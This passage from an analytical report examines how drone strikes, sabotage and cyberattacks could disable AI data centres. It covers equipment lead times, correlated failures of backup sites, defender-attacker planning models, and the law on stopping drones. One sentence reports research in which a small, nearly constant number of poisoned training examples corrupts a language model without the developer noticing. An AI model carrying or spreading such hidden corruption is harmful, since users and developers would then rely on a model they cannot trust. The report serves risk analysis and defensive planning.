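One reason for such delays is that manufacturers typically build transformers to order. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that buyers who would have waited about six months four years ago now wait over two years. Other estimates vary with the size of the transformer and the date:

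- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.
- Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025. Switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits, took 44 weeks.
- The head of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, spoke of waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).
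- Analysts at PwC put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to pv magazine USA (2026).

A war could lengthen the wait for transformers. Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University estimate that, if demand for electricity stays high, the United States will be almost 15 per cent short of transformers over the next four years. If a trade disruption also cut off up to 70 per cent of the materials from unstable trading partners, the shortage would grow to about 25 per cent. If demand grows only modestly, however, they expect supply to be sufficient.

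Accelerators are slow to replace mainly because so many customers are already waiting for them. The last stages of production are fairly quick, and Epoch AI notes that companies usually sell finished AI chips weeks or months after the main components are ready. But NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, says manufacturing lead times have exceeded twelve months for some products. In October 2026, TSMC's chairman said that demand was still far ahead of supply and that it was impossible to tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

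Servers also need much cheaper chips that can be just as hard to get. In April 2026, analysts expected the wait for chips that manage a server's power supply to grow from 21–26 weeks to 35–40 weeks, according to Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026). The wait for chips that let engineers monitor and control a server remotely was growing from 11–16 weeks to 21–26 weeks.

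Since October 2023, the United States has required licences to export NVIDIA's more powerful chips to some countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to NVIDIA's quarterly report of August 2026. A Gulf company that lost such chips in a strike might therefore have to wait for a licence as well as for replacements to be made.

Lead times apply to new orders, and a large company may not need to place one. A hyperscaler with several campuses under construction could send accelerators and transformers meant for a new site to the damaged one, which would speed up recovery but delay the new campus. It could also pay more than other buyers, and Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". According to estimates collected by Kommersant, even Yandex should need only about six months to replace its equipment, despite the export ban. A small cloud company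 with one site and no orders in progress would probably wait much longer.

The owner can order everything at once, so reopening has to wait at least until the slowest item arrives. Builders and electricians then have to install and test it all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites this labour and the expense as reasons data centres are hard to replace.

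### Measuring severity

One simple way to measure the severity of a failure is to multiply the share of capacity lost by how long the loss lasts. If a whole cloud region counts as one unit, the result is in region-hours. Take a region with three equal availability zones:

- A software failure stops the whole region for 15 hours: 1 × 15 = 15 region-hours.
- A strike puts one zone out of action for six months, or 4,380 hours: 1/3 × 4,380 = 1,460 region-hours.

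The strike is about 97 times as severe, even though two-thirds of the region kept running. The software failure would have to stop the whole region for 1,460 hours, or about two months, to match it.

The examples are close to real events. The October 2025 outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although it was an accident and many running servers stayed healthy. The drone strikes on AWS's Emirati region were worse than the example because they disabled two of the three zones. By mid-November 2026, the loss of those two zones had added up to about 4,100 region-hours, not counting the problems in the third.

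A customer may rank the two failures differently. Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, needs 600 accelerators. If it rents 300 in each of three zones, the software failure is worse for it than the fire. When one zone burns, Larkspur still has the 600 it needs, but when the software failure takes down the whole region, its chatbot is offline for 15 hours.

If Larkspur rents only 200 accelerators in each zone, the strike takes away a third of what it needs. If it finds 200 in another region after ten days, it loses the equivalent of 80 hours of full service (1/3 × 240 hours). That is more than five times the 15 hours it would lose in the software failure, but far less than the 1,460 it would lose by waiting six months for the building to reopen. The provider's loss therefore overstates the loss to customers who can move, but understates it for those whose only copy of their data was in the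 building.

The measure also counts every hour of lost capacity as equally harmful, but a hospital may cope more easily with slower computers for a month than with no computers for 15 hours.

### How far one attack can reach

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes.

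Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could not download a correction, so staff often had to repair them one at a time. Even so, many were back within hours. Ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

This was an accident, but an attacker who gained control of a similar update system could cause the same kind of failure deliberately, and perhaps make it harder to repair. No single strike could damage computers in so many places. An attacker using drones needs at least one per building, and Ukraine had to hit Yandex on three separate nights to damage three sites.

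A brief failure of many computers can still cause a similar loss to a long failure of far fewer. If CrowdStrike's update had disabled the 8.5 million computers for an average of two days, the total loss would have been 408 million machine-hours. A campus with 100,000 servers that closed for six months would lose 438 million. The two-day average and the campus are hypothetical, and office computers do very different work from AI servers, but the comparison shows how much duration matters.

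The damage from a physical attack stays local, but the disruption can spread far. In AWS's Emirati region, for example, the undamaged zone was disrupted along with the two damaged ones. In a cyberattack, the damage itself can spread, because malicious code can copy itself or travel with an update.

Physical attacks and cyberattacks therefore call for different precautions. Placing data centers far apart limits the damage from drones and fires, while running varied software limits the damage from malicious code. Varied software helped in a similar way when CrowdStrike released a faulty update in 2024, because computers without its product kept working.

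### What the attacker needs and wants

Higgins describes physical threats as "rooted in proximity", because someone has to be near the site or the equipment that supplies it. Long-range drones and missiles make this less true, but most attacks of that kind are still limited to governments and well-armed groups. Arson and sabotage require much less equipment, though the attacker risks injury or arrest.

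A cyberattacker can work from another continent and try again after each failure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists attackers ranging from governments, with large teams and their own networks, to thrill-seekers using tools that anyone can download. It also cites earlier research in which estimates of the cost of an attack differed by a factor of a million. Some cyberattacks are therefore cheap, but shutting down a hyperscaler's region would probably cost far more than breaking into a poorly defended small business.

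Physical attacks and cyberattacks also suit different aims. A thief who wants to copy an AI model, or a spy who wants to read its users' conversations, needs the data centre to keep running. A criminal who encrypts a company's files can offer to unlock them for a ransom, but an attacker who burns down a building cannot offer to restore it. An attacker can still use force to support a demand by threatening it in advance, as Iran did in October 2026.

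A cyberattacker may also corrupt a system without stopping it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research in which the number of harmful training examples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant however large the training set was. The developer might not notice for a long time and could keep offering the model to customers, whereas a drone strike would be obvious to the owner.

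Force may be more attractive than a cyberattack to governments that only want to put a data centre out of action. Lohn reports that many researchers regard the effects of cyberattacks as historically small and reversible, and that the limited role of cyberattacks in Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives this view some support. The strikes of autumn 2026 add to the evidence, since Russia and Ukraine both have capable hackers but still used weapons against each other's data centres after more than four years of war. But Lohn also notes that this view may underrate the value of long-term spying, which requires no damage.

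### Identifying the attacker, and retaliation

There was little doubt about who carried out most of the strikes in 2026, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine all acknowledged attacking data centres. Intentions were sometimes less clear, as with the near miss in Bahrain in March. Sabotage can also leave the culprit unknown, and investigators may not be able to tell whether damage to a cable was deliberate.

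Cyberattackers can hide behind other people's computers, and some work for criminal groups that a government protects or directs. Help Net Security describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which two rival countries try to build up their own AI computing and weaken each other's. Cyberattacks leave less evidence of who acted than physical strikes do, and Help Net Security concludes that an adversary would probably try them first.

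The model is qualitative and is not supported by numerical simulation. The countries that attacked data centres in 2026 used drones and missiles, but they were already at war and had little reason to hide. Between rivals at peace, an untraceable cyberattack remains the more likely choice.

How a victim responds depends partly on whether it knows whom to blame. Ukraine knew, and retaliated against Yandex about two weeks after Russia's first strikes. Responses to cyberattacks are usually more restrained. Lohn considers 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, including that it escalates within cyberspace but has not yet spread beyond it. A government has less reason to answer a cyberattack with missiles if the damage is reversible, nobody has died and it is unsure who was responsible. Governments might not be as restrained if malicious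 code killed people or destroyed a $30 billion campus.

### Where the two kinds merge

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of malicious code destroying machinery. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside experts estimate that it ruined about a thousand centrifuges, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel.

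Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges that Iran could not restore from a backup and had to replace. The code also spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere, as malicious software often does. But its physical damage was as local as a bomb's, because its makers had designed it for the equipment at Natanz.

Data centres also use software to control their power and cooling, so a cyberattack could in principle damage their equipment. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a purely remote attack that destabilised an AI data centre's local power supply. Simulations leave out many of the protections and human responses at a real site, and there seems to be no public case of malicious code wrecking an AI data centre.

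Physical access can also lead to a cyberattack, because an intruder or a dishonest employee inside the building may be able to reach systems that are closed to outsiders. Higgins adds that hackers can weaken a site's physical protection by disabling its cameras, locks or alarms. A company could miss both dangers if its guards and software engineers never speak to each other.

Hackers can also gather information for a military strike. AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*, published about four months before drones hit the company's own sites, calls this "cyber-enabled kinetic targeting" and describes two cases:

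- A group suspected of working for the IRGC searched for the location of a particular ship on 27 January 2024. Five days later, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at the ship, without success.
- On 17 June 2025, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry gained access to live video from cameras in Jerusalem. Iran launched widespread missile attacks on the city six days later, and Israeli officials said it was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim.

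The second case has better evidence because the Israeli statement supports it. In the first, AWS infers the connection from the timing, and the Houthis could have found the ship in other ways. Neither case involved a data centre. Hacking would probably help less in attacking a data centre than a ship, because a data centre doesn't move and its address is usually known.

Stuxnet and the Jerusalem cameras are difficult to classify because the attacker's method and the resulting damage are separate. Recovery time depends mostly on the damage. A wrecked cooling system needs new parts whether a drone or a malicious program wrecked it, and owners can restore deleted software from a backup whether a hacker abroad or an intruder in the building deleted it. The number of places an attack can damage at once depends mostly on the method, because code, unlike a drone, can copy itself. The worst combination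 would be malicious code that destroyed equipment at many sites at once. This would be hard to achieve because different sites use different equipment, but if it succeeded, the owners would all need replacement parts from the same few suppliers at the same time.

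## Why can backup sites fail against a deliberate attack?

A backup site helps only if it survives whatever destroyed the first one. Accidents seldom hit two buildings tens of kilometres apart at the same time, but an attacker can choose to hit both. A company that considers only separate accidents may therefore underestimate its risk of losing every site by a factor of thousands.

### Independent failures

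Two failures are independent if one does not make the other more likely. AWS tries to make failures in its availability zones independent. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, zones in the same region do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS updates their software at different times so that a faulty update does not hit them all at once. Services such as server rental should therefore "fail independently" in each zone, according to AWS's *Zonal services*.

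Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely in a given year. (The probabilities in this and later examples are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A fourth zone would reduce it to one in 100 million.

If copy j of a service works with probability pⱼ, the chance that at least one of k copies works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on spreading AI inference over many machines, gives this general formula and calls it an optimistic bound when failures share causes.

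Very low risk estimates from such formulas deserve suspicion. *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding* (2013), which compares ways of storing data, points out that once the calculated risk is small enough, other risks dominate. For four zones to fail together only once in 100 million years, they would have to survive many earthquakes and wars.

### Causes that zones share

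The beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear safety engineering, allows for shared causes. It divides each component's risk into a part that affects only that component and a part, called beta, that affects all of them together. If beta is a tenth, each zone's 1 per cent risk consists of 0.9 per cent from its own accidents and 0.1 per cent from events that stop every zone:

- All three zones fail through separate accidents: 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or less than one in a million.
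- One event stops all three: 0.001, or one in a thousand.

The total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the first estimate, even though each zone is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth zone hardly helps, because the shared event would stop that one too. Even if beta were only a hundredth, the chance of losing every zone would be one in 10,000.

Backup sites can also fail together without an attacker. The Uptime Institute describes an AWS outage in which all three zones in a region failed. Even when zones are in separate buildings, the services that run across them can spread the effects of a fault. AWS gives an example in which one zone has a fault that automatic checks cannot detect. A request that passes through two services, each spread evenly over three zones, avoids the faulty zone with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. If the second service handles each request in the zone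 where it arrived, the probability rises to 2/3. AWS therefore keeps some of its basic services separate in each zone, which makes them more complicated to run.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* lists attacks among the causes that can destroy several copies of data at once. It recommends keeping copies under separate administration and in separate locations, since extra copies add little protection if the same event can destroy them all.

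Engineers can estimate beta, the fraction of failures that share a common cause, from records of past failures. Nuclear plant operators have kept such records for decades, but there is no comparable record of wartime attacks on data centres. Unlike equipment that wears out, an attacker can also adapt to the defences.

### When someone chooses the sites

Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone attacks all three zones, and that each strike has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its zone. The chance of losing all three in a given year is 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.7 per cent.

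| Assumption | Yearly chance of losing all three zones | Chance of losing all four, with a fourth zone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| A tenth of the risk comes from shared causes | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| An attacker strikes every zone | About 1 in 150 | About 1 in 210 |

Each zone's yearly chance of being destroyed by the attacker is 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4 per cent, only slightly higher than the 1 per cent chance from accidents in the first example. An analyst who used that 1.4 per cent and treated the zones as independent would put the chance of losing all three at less than three in a million. That is 2,500 times too low, because one decision by the attacker puts all three zones at risk.

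The calculation still assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently. If the same air defences protect all three zones, the strikes may all succeed or all fail, and the chance of total loss could be as high as 1.4 per cent. If the attacker can strike any surviving zone a second time, the chance of destroying each zone rises to 91 per cent, and the chance of total loss rises to about 1.5 per cent.

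Nobody can estimate these inputs well, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. If an attack were one-tenth as likely, total loss would still be almost 700 times as likely as in the first calculation.

### Planning against an attacker

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, call random failure a "poor paradigm" for systems that face intelligent adversaries. They worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School and used methods from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. Their models have up to three stages:

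1. The defender spends a limited budget, for example on strengthening sites or adding new ones.
2. The attacker sees the result and chooses the attack that does the most damage.
3. The operator moves work to whatever still functions, so as to keep the damage as low as possible.

The defender looks for the plan that leaves the least damage after the attack and the operator's response. Mathematically, this is a minimum of a maximum of a minimum. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) explain in *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures* that analysts can also model two stages at a time. They can use an attacker-defender model, which covers the attack and the operator's response, to see how vulnerable the existing system is. A defender-attacker model helps them plan defences against a known adversary.

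For example, a hypothetical company needs 800 accelerators to serve its users. It has 600 at its largest site and 400 at each of two others. It can afford either to make the largest site invulnerable or to open a fourth site with 300 accelerators. The table shows how many accelerators short it would be after the worst possible attack.

| Sites the attacker can hit | No new defence | Strengthen the largest site | Open a fourth site |
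|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 500 |

The fourth site is the better investment if the attacker can hit two sites, but strengthening the largest site is better if the attacker can hit three. The company therefore needs to know how many sites the attacker can hit at once, and it is likely to be unsure. Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of attacks and using common sense to choose among the results. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) notes the practical drawback that analysts must rerun a three-stage model whenever the attacker's resources, the defence budget or the demand changes.

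No real building is invulnerable, either. Affar and Medal (2024), in *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems*, note that existing models assume defences and attacks always work, and they propose one in which each succeeds only with some probability. If a strike on the strengthened site in the example had a 50% chance of success, an attacker with three strikes would leave the company short of 200 accelerators half the time and all 800 the other half. The average shortfall would be 500, the same as with the fourth site, so strengthening would no longer have an advantage.

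Brown and colleagues also assume that the attacker understands the system perfectly. They consider this prudent because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage. The defender needs detailed knowledge too, including the capacity of each part and how work can move between them. A cloud provider knows this about its own sites, but its customers usually don't.

### Why the obvious defence can be wrong

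Protecting everything the worst attack would hit may not be a company's best defence. Brown and colleagues tested this on a hypothetical power grid with 69 lines, in which the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no defences, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. The best defence reduced this to $421,028, but protected only two of the four lines in that attack. When the researchers required the defender to protect all four, and chose the other four lines as well as possible, the cost was $538,192, almost 28 per cent higher.

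For similar reasons, they warn against choosing which data centres to protect by working down a ranked list. The best pair to protect may not include the best single one, just as a town with one bomb-disposal truck would probably station it in the centre but might station two trucks in two other places.

They recommend protecting groups of critical components together, rather than backing up the least reliable ones. They also find that secrecy can be valuable. In a model of an American border area, visible patrols and sensors gave at most an 11 per cent chance of detecting an infiltrator, while a hidden sensor field and surprise roadblocks gave a 60 per cent chance. The researchers expected infiltrators to learn about these hidden measures eventually. Large data centres are harder to hide than sensors, as Epoch AI's use of satellite images shows, but an operator can keep secret which site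 holds the backup.

Deliberate attacks are more predictable than random ones, which helps the defender. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) measures "defensibility", or how far a modest investment in defence reduces the damage. In one of its examples, with a single attack, defensibility averages 53 per cent against a deliberate attacker but less than 9 per cent against a random one. When there are many sites, a random attack will probably hit an unprotected one, whereas a deliberate attacker tends to choose the most valuable sites, which the defender can protect first.

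Protecting only some sites may just send the attacker to another. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) shows that a defender who wants to deter every attack must secure all the vulnerable facilities in advance. Protecting a few can still reduce the damage, but the owner should expect an attack on one of the others.

### How much spare capacity is enough?

Surviving sites also need room for the work of the ones that failed. Suppose a company has N equal sites and uses a fraction u of each one's capacity, so the total work would fill N × u sites. If k sites fail, N − k remain. They can do all the work only if N × u is no more than N − k, which means that

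u ≤ (N − k) / N.

| Equal sites | Sites lost | Highest safe utilisation | Spare capacity, as a share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 200% |
| 6 | 1 | 83% | 20% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 100% |

The first row shows AWS's own practice. Its services that run in three zones have 50 per cent more capacity than they need, and each zone runs at about 66 per cent of the level AWS has tested. When AWS's Emirati region lost two zones, the third could have carried the full load only if each zone had been running at no more than 33 per cent. Yandex had practised losing one of its six data centres, but it lost two and part of a third. A company with six equal sites could run them at 83 per cent if it planned for the loss of one, but at only 50 per cent if it planned for the loss of three.

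The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every surviving site can do any of the work and already has the necessary data. It also assumes that all sites have the same capacity. If they differ, an attacker may choose the largest, so the operator has to subtract the actual capacity of those sites instead of counting sites.

Spare capacity is expensive for AI because accelerators cost a lot even when idle. Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, can survive losing one of its three zones with 900 accelerators. To survive losing two, it needs its full 600 in each zone, or 1,800 in total. At an invented price of $3 an hour for each accelerator, the additional 900 cost about $24 million a year.

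The value of the additional machines depends on which of the earlier calculations Larkspur believes. They help only if exactly two zones fail, because nothing is left running if all three do. If zones fail independently, the chance of losing exactly two in a year is about one in 3,400, and the machines pay for themselves only if they prevent a loss of roughly $80 billion. With the 2 per cent chance of an attack, the probability rises to about 0.9 per cent and the break-even loss falls to about $2.7 billion. A small company has far less than that to lose, so it would be right to refuse in either case, but the operator of a national payment system might decide differently.

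The sample application in *New Directions in Cloud Programming* (2021) has to keep working through failures in two zones, except for a machine-learning task, which gets less protection because reserving GPUs for it is expensive. An operator can recover part of the cost of spare accelerators by using them for work that can wait, such as training, and stopping that work in an emergency.

Brown and colleagues observed a similar problem in supply chains. A company that removes every unnecessary route saves money, but then breaking any remaining link cuts something off. They found that adding a few alternative routes, or moving spare capacity to a better place, could sometimes reduce the risk cheaply. For Larkspur, moving spare capacity may be more useful than buying more.

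### Distant regions

After the first strike in the UAE, customers who had spread their work across availability zones mostly kept running, and the serious trouble began when a second zone failed. Wolde-Lule therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don’t help*, that "the redundancy model loses" when it meets a real threat.

AWS never promised that its zones would survive a war. They are within 100 km of each other, and many drones can fly much farther than that. Engineers also tend to plan for smaller losses. *BtrLog* (2026), a system for recording changes to cloud databases, can run on six machines, two in each of three zones, to withstand the loss of one zone and one more machine. Losing two zones would remove four machines, one more than this setup is designed to withstand. Stark and Wilkie (2026), in *Sovereign 2.0*, likewise find that designers often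 prepare for failures within a region, but not for having to leave it during a crisis.

Placing backup sites in distant regions can make them much less likely to fail together in a war. Larkspur could divide its 900 accelerators equally among three regions on different continents, instead of three zones in one region. It would still have 600 after losing any one region, and a war in the Gulf would be unlikely to reach the other two. Moving data between the regions would cost more, and some users would wait slightly longer for answers.

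How much a backup region helps depends on how likely it is to fail if the first region fails. For example, a region might have a 2 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war. If its backup is in a neighbouring country and would then have a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed too, the yearly chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If the backup is on another continent and that chance is 1 per cent, the yearly chance of losing both falls to 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

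A backup protects against an attack only if it is beyond the attacker's reach or somewhere the attacker has strong reasons not to strike, and either condition may change during a long war. AWS's regions in the UAE and Bahrain are in different countries, but Iran could reach both. Yandex's damaged sites were farther apart than AWS's zones but still within range of Ukrainian drones.

Backup sites farther away worked for many customers. Amazon reported during the disruption in Bahrain that a large number were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Customers who had not prepared found it harder to move. On 4 March, AWS acknowledged that the tools for moving servers and databases out of the UAE were impaired, according to an update quoted in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026). MongoDB, a database company, later reported in its status notice *Impaired Cluster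 Operations* that customers could not move work out of Bahrain at all.

Sites in distant regions can still fail together if they depend on the same login system or control software. Even when a backup works, people may delay switching to it. Stark and Wilkie note that someone needs the authority to redirect traffic, relax the usual rules and start up capacity in another region. If nobody has settled who that is before the attack, the backup may stay unused while managers and lawyers decide.

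## Have cyber defences outpaced physical defences?

Cyber defences are well ahead of physical ones in law and in published standards, and probably in spending. A company can block any traffic from its own network, but in most countries it cannot legally bring down a drone over its own building. Cyber defences may still be inadequate. In November 2026 an AI model broke into a well-protected test network in all 12 attempts, and British officials reported a marked rise in real attacks that use AI.

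The answer also depends on what counts as a physical defence. Data centres have fences, locks, cameras and guards to keep out burglars and spies. Few could stop or withstand an explosive arriving by air, so the gap between cyber and physical defences is widest for that kind of attack.

### Spending

Many data centres spend 5 per cent or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and large companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1 per cent, according to *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025). The paper was written for the Security Industry Association, which gains if data centres spend more because its members sell products such as cameras and locks. It cites no survey for these percentages, which are best read as informed estimates from people in the trade.

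Even a small share of a very large budget can pay for a lot of physical security. One per cent of a $10 billion building project is $100 million. But Dunton's breakdown of a typical budget covers land, buildings, power, cooling and fire suppression, not computers. If a hypothetical AI campus had $10 billion of buildings and $20 billion of chips, spending 5 per cent of the building budget on security would come to $500 million, or less than 2 per cent of the site's value.

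There is no matching figure for cyber security. A cloud company pays for it mostly through salaries and software each year, and shares the cost among all its sites. Guards' wages are also a running cost, so Dunton's percentages leave them out. The percentages show that physical protection is a small part of construction costs, but not that cyber security gets more money.

Cyber security has also been neglected. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with long-standing weaknesses that AI can now find.

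Concern about the physical security of data centres seems to have grown faster than budgets for it. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington research group, cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. Yet the report calls for only an extra $2 billion by 2030 for the cyber and physical defences of American AI data centres, compared with at least $500 billion more for the computing itself.

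### Standards written for burglars and thieves

Dunton reports that builders often cut security when money runs short, but less often in data centres than in other industries, because the cuts could cause trouble in an audit. Audit criteria therefore matter a good deal.

Many cloud customers want their provider to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. The standard covers buildings, but the accompanying guidance treats explosives as something a person or vehicle might carry in, and recommends inspections at the entrance. The Uptime Institute's tier ratings grade the redundancy of a site's power and cooling. A data centre could earn the certificate and a high tier rating without anyone assessing the effects of a drone strike on its roof.

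Dunton's paper discusses fences, gates, cameras and access control at length but does not mention drones or explosives. Kiersten Todt, a former chief of staff at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was also thinking mainly of break-ins when she warned of physical threats in IT Brew's *Former CISA chief of staff warns that data centers face physical threats* (2025). She listed stolen information first among the consequences.

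A few people took a broader view before the strikes in the Gulf. In November 2025, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* called data centres "perilously exposed" and argued for treating them as national defence assets. The engineering knowledge existed too. The US Defense Department's construction standards have for years required its own buildings to account for bombs, but nobody required the same of commercial data centres.

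Security rules written specifically for AI focus on theft. The most influential is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. Anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's permission. RAND describes five security levels. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, while one at level 5 could stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable governments.

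The levels include physical measures, but these mainly guard against intruders who want to copy the weights or tamper with the machines, so a campus could reach level 5 and still burn down after a drone strike.

Later rules have also prioritised preventing theft. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels when it recommends protection for more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security measures, mainly to make its weights harder to steal. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, covers the protection of developers' physical infrastructure as well as their models, but its stated purpose is to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. In its AI Action Plan, also published in July 2025, the American government promised high-security data-centre standards for military and intelligence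 work. According to the American Security Project, nobody had produced them by June 2026.

There are good reasons to put preventing theft first. A developer can eventually rebuild a data centre, but it can't recall a stolen model, and a thief could use a dangerous one against people anywhere. Still, some protection against theft makes destruction more harmful. RAND recommends keeping a model's weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, because every extra copy is another one to steal, whereas a company worried about drones wants copies in several distant places. Storing an encrypted copy far away and keeping the key somewhere else partly meets both needs. This protects the model but doesn't keep the service running if the data centre is destroyed.

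### Who may stop a drone?

A company has much more freedom to defend its own computers than the air above its own buildings. If it finds an intruder in its network, it can disconnect the intruder, delete the malicious code and block the connection. It is usually not allowed to hack the attacker's computers in return, but it can do nearly anything on its own machines.

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime, and jamming its radio signals breaks communications law. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) explains that until December 2025, only federal agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department could stop drones. The SAFER SKIES Act then extended the power to state and local police who complete federal training. It lets them deal with a "credible threat" to critical infrastructure, among other things, according to the text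 quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*.

Few police forces can use this power yet. The rule that puts the Act into practice, published in July 2026, makes a single FBI centre in Alabama responsible for training. By that month the centre had trained staff from only 46 agencies, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce. The United States has around 18,000 police agencies, so this is about one in 400. The Attorney General may approve more training sites, and the Chamber, which represents businesses, wants more.

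Legal details are also unsettled. CTIA, which represents wireless companies, is challenging related decisions by the Federal Communications Commission and says one of them contradicts the commission's earlier interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). Even detecting a drone can raise questions under surveillance law, because some detectors read its radio signals. The Justice Department clarified on 3 December 2026 which detection methods police may use, but the approved ways of stopping a drone remain limited (Wilkinson, *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*, 2026).

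Data centres are not the first priority for the police. SecurityInfoWatch mentions $500 million of federal money for protecting the 2026 football World Cup from drones. A rural sheriff with a small staff may now be the nearest help for a data centre campus worth tens of billions of dollars. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need the industry's support to plan, train and prepare for emergencies at these sites.

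The Act gave private owners no direct power, though they can plan with the police. *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, by the law firm Woods Rogers, suggests that one of the Act's reporting requirements may eventually lead to more power for owners. Benard's *Private Industry Needs Anti-Drone Defenses Too* argues that companies need their own defences because the government cannot protect every site.

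The main objection is that guards would make mistakes. Owners had registered more than a million drones in the United States by the end of 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), and most flights are legal. A guard who jammed the wrong drone could bring it down on somebody or interfere with nearby phones and aircraft. Training would reduce that risk, but the country is already struggling to train enough police.

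More powers would help mainly against small drones flown by criminals or activists, and would have done little to protect Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Stopping long-range military drones and missiles requires air defences, and CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that technology companies "do not have their own armies or air defenses". Even armed forces cannot stop every attack. Newsweek cites an Associated Press analysis in which more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allies damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with American equipment by the end of August 2026. A data centre with a licence to jam drones would probably not have done better than bases with soldiers on them.

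The law in Europe is similar. In Britain, deliberately interfering with radio signals is an offence, and mainly the police and armed forces have powers to stop drones. In the EU, each country makes its own rules. According to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026), European officials were considering in October 2026 whether to let utilities and other infrastructure companies bring down drones, out of fear that attacks could cut off power to millions of people.

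Russia has put more of the burden of defence on companies. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a decree from late August that allows the government to take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it, including against drones. Some data centres had begun to strengthen their defences. About six weeks after the decree, Ukraine hit three of Yandex's sites in four days. That was too little time for much building work, so the strikes are not a fair test of the decree, but the threat of a takeover does not give operators a way to shoot down drones.

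### Critical-infrastructure status

Governments use the term critical infrastructure for services that a country can hardly do without, such as electricity and water. Being on the list usually brings government advice and a responsible agency, and sometimes legal duties. Data centres have a different status in each of these places:

| Place | Status of data centres | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
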